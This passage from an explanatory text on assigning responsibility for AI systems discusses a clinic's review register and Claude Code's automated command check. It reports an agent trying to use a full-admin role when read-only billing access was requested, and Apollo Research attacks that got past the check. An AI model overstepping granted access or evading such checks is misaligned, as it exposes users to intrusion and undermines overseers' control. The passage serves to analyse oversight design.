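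| AB 316 | The same proof of fault and causation as before | Both sides |

Who holds the evidence can matter as much as who has the burden of proof. Electrek reports that the judge in the Tesla case sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A buyer can reduce this risk with a contract that gives it a copy of the logs.

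### A procedure for revising responsibilities

A fair division of duties can become unfair when the system, the staff or the workload changes. In the lung cancer example at the beginning, the physician could confirm results properly until the manager cancelled the laboratory's contract. She kept the duty but had lost the means to fulfil it. A written procedure should catch such changes:

1. List the decisions that affect outcomes, including those that someone makes long before any particular case, such as setting thresholds and accepting updates.
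2. Name an owner for each decision, and record the evidence that this person can notice problems in time and has the authority to act.
3. Choose in advance which results will trigger a review.
4. State who may change the arrangement. Anyone should be able to add a safeguard immediately, but removing one should require evidence and a second signature.
5. Record each change with its date, the system version, the evidence, the people who approved it and the people they informed.
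6. Test the new arrangement, and move the duties along with the control.

For the clinic, the register might look like this:

| Decision | Owner | What triggers a review | Who may change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm positive results | Laboratory pathologist | Fewer than 20 of 30 planted errors caught | Medical director |
| Set the program's alarm threshold | Medical director | A missed cancer, or a rise in false alarms | Medical director and pathologist |
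| Keep or cancel the laboratory | Clinic manager | Any proposal to cancel | Manager and medical director together |
| Accept a software update | Medical director | 22 or more errors in 100 new cases | Medical director, who may restore the old version at once |

The first trigger, a score below 20 on the 30 planted errors, is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. If the pathologist normally catches 80% of planted errors, she will score below 20 by chance about 3% of the time. If her catch rate has fallen to 50%, she will score below 20 about 95% of the time. Thirty planted errors are too few to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 70%.

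Under this register, the manager would have had to propose cancelling the laboratory instead of cancelling it alone, and someone would then have had to ask who would confirm the results afterwards. If the medical director had still agreed, there would be a record that both the manager and the director knew the physician lacked the training.

The record also protects people from being judged in hindsight. If a later test shows that a threshold was too high, the clinic should change it, but it should judge what staff did last year by the rule and the evidence they had then.

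### Who answers for a missed command

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default division of duties in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. New sessions now send each command to the automated check instead of asking the programmer. Anthropic based the change partly on the test in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Users can switch back, and an organisation's administrator can set the default for everyone or turn the automated mode off.

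If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, control returns to the programmer, who has to approve commands manually. This rule is easy to state and log, but it only counts blocks. It therefore returns control when the check is strict, whether or not the strictness is justified, and provides no protection when the check lets a dangerous command through. Random audits of the allowed commands would cover that case.

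False alarms alone should rarely trigger the rule. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to accumulate twenty false alarms. So a programmer who suddenly has to approve commands again has reason to suspect that something unusual is happening. By then, they may not have been following the agent's work for hours.

An example from Anthropic shows how responsibility shifts. A staff member asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The check blocked the attempt, but suppose it hadn't, and an intruder had later got in through the new role.

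Under manual approval, the programmer would have seen the command and clicked "yes". He could have taken as long as he wanted, noticed the role's name and used his authority to refuse, so he would bear much of the moral responsibility. Anthropic and his employer would also bear some if they offered no other safeguard despite knowing that users approve 97% of prompts.

Under the automated check, the programmer never sees the command, so he can't be to blame for approving it. He and others still made earlier decisions that mattered:

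- The programmer or an administrator gave the agent credentials that could create such a role.
- The administrator allowed automated mode on an account where a mistake could be serious.
- Anthropic designed the check and made it the default.

A programmer who knew that Anthropic advises reviewing important changes to live systems, but let the agent use the company's main account unsupervised, knowingly took a risk. A programmer who never chose a default mode and missed the notice about the new default has a better excuse, and Anthropic bears more of the responsibility for the choice of mode.

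Assigning responsibility in advance does not determine legal liability, which depends largely on contracts and local law. In California, though, neither Anthropic nor the employer could defend itself against an injured customer by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

Anthropic's later tests also show why a revision needs testing on cases that were previously handled correctly, as well as on past failures. The safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

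### Whether to name one accountable person

Some organisations want a single named person to answer for each AI system. An injured patient then knows whom to ask for an explanation, and the named person has a reason to read the test results. Naming one person also eases the problem of many hands, since at least one person can't assume that somebody else is checking.

The danger is that the organisation will name whoever works most directly with the system. Listing a programmer on a form as "accountable for all agent actions" gives him no more control over the automated check. If something goes wrong, the form makes it easier to blame him and harder to see who chose the arrangement.

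British financial regulation offers a partial solution. Banks must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The manager must answer for what happened but isn't automatically to blame. Senior managers also have the power to change how people work, which a reviewer on the night shift doesn't have.

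The case for naming someone is convincing if that person can change the arrangement. They should accept the role in writing, see the evidence about how well the arrangement works, and be free to suspend the system or resign the role if nobody fixes a known fault. Others should remain responsible for their own decisions, because one person rarely controls all of them. At Uber, Vasquez would still have been responsible for watching the road, but the register would also have listed whoever decided that one operator per car was enough, and their evidence for it.
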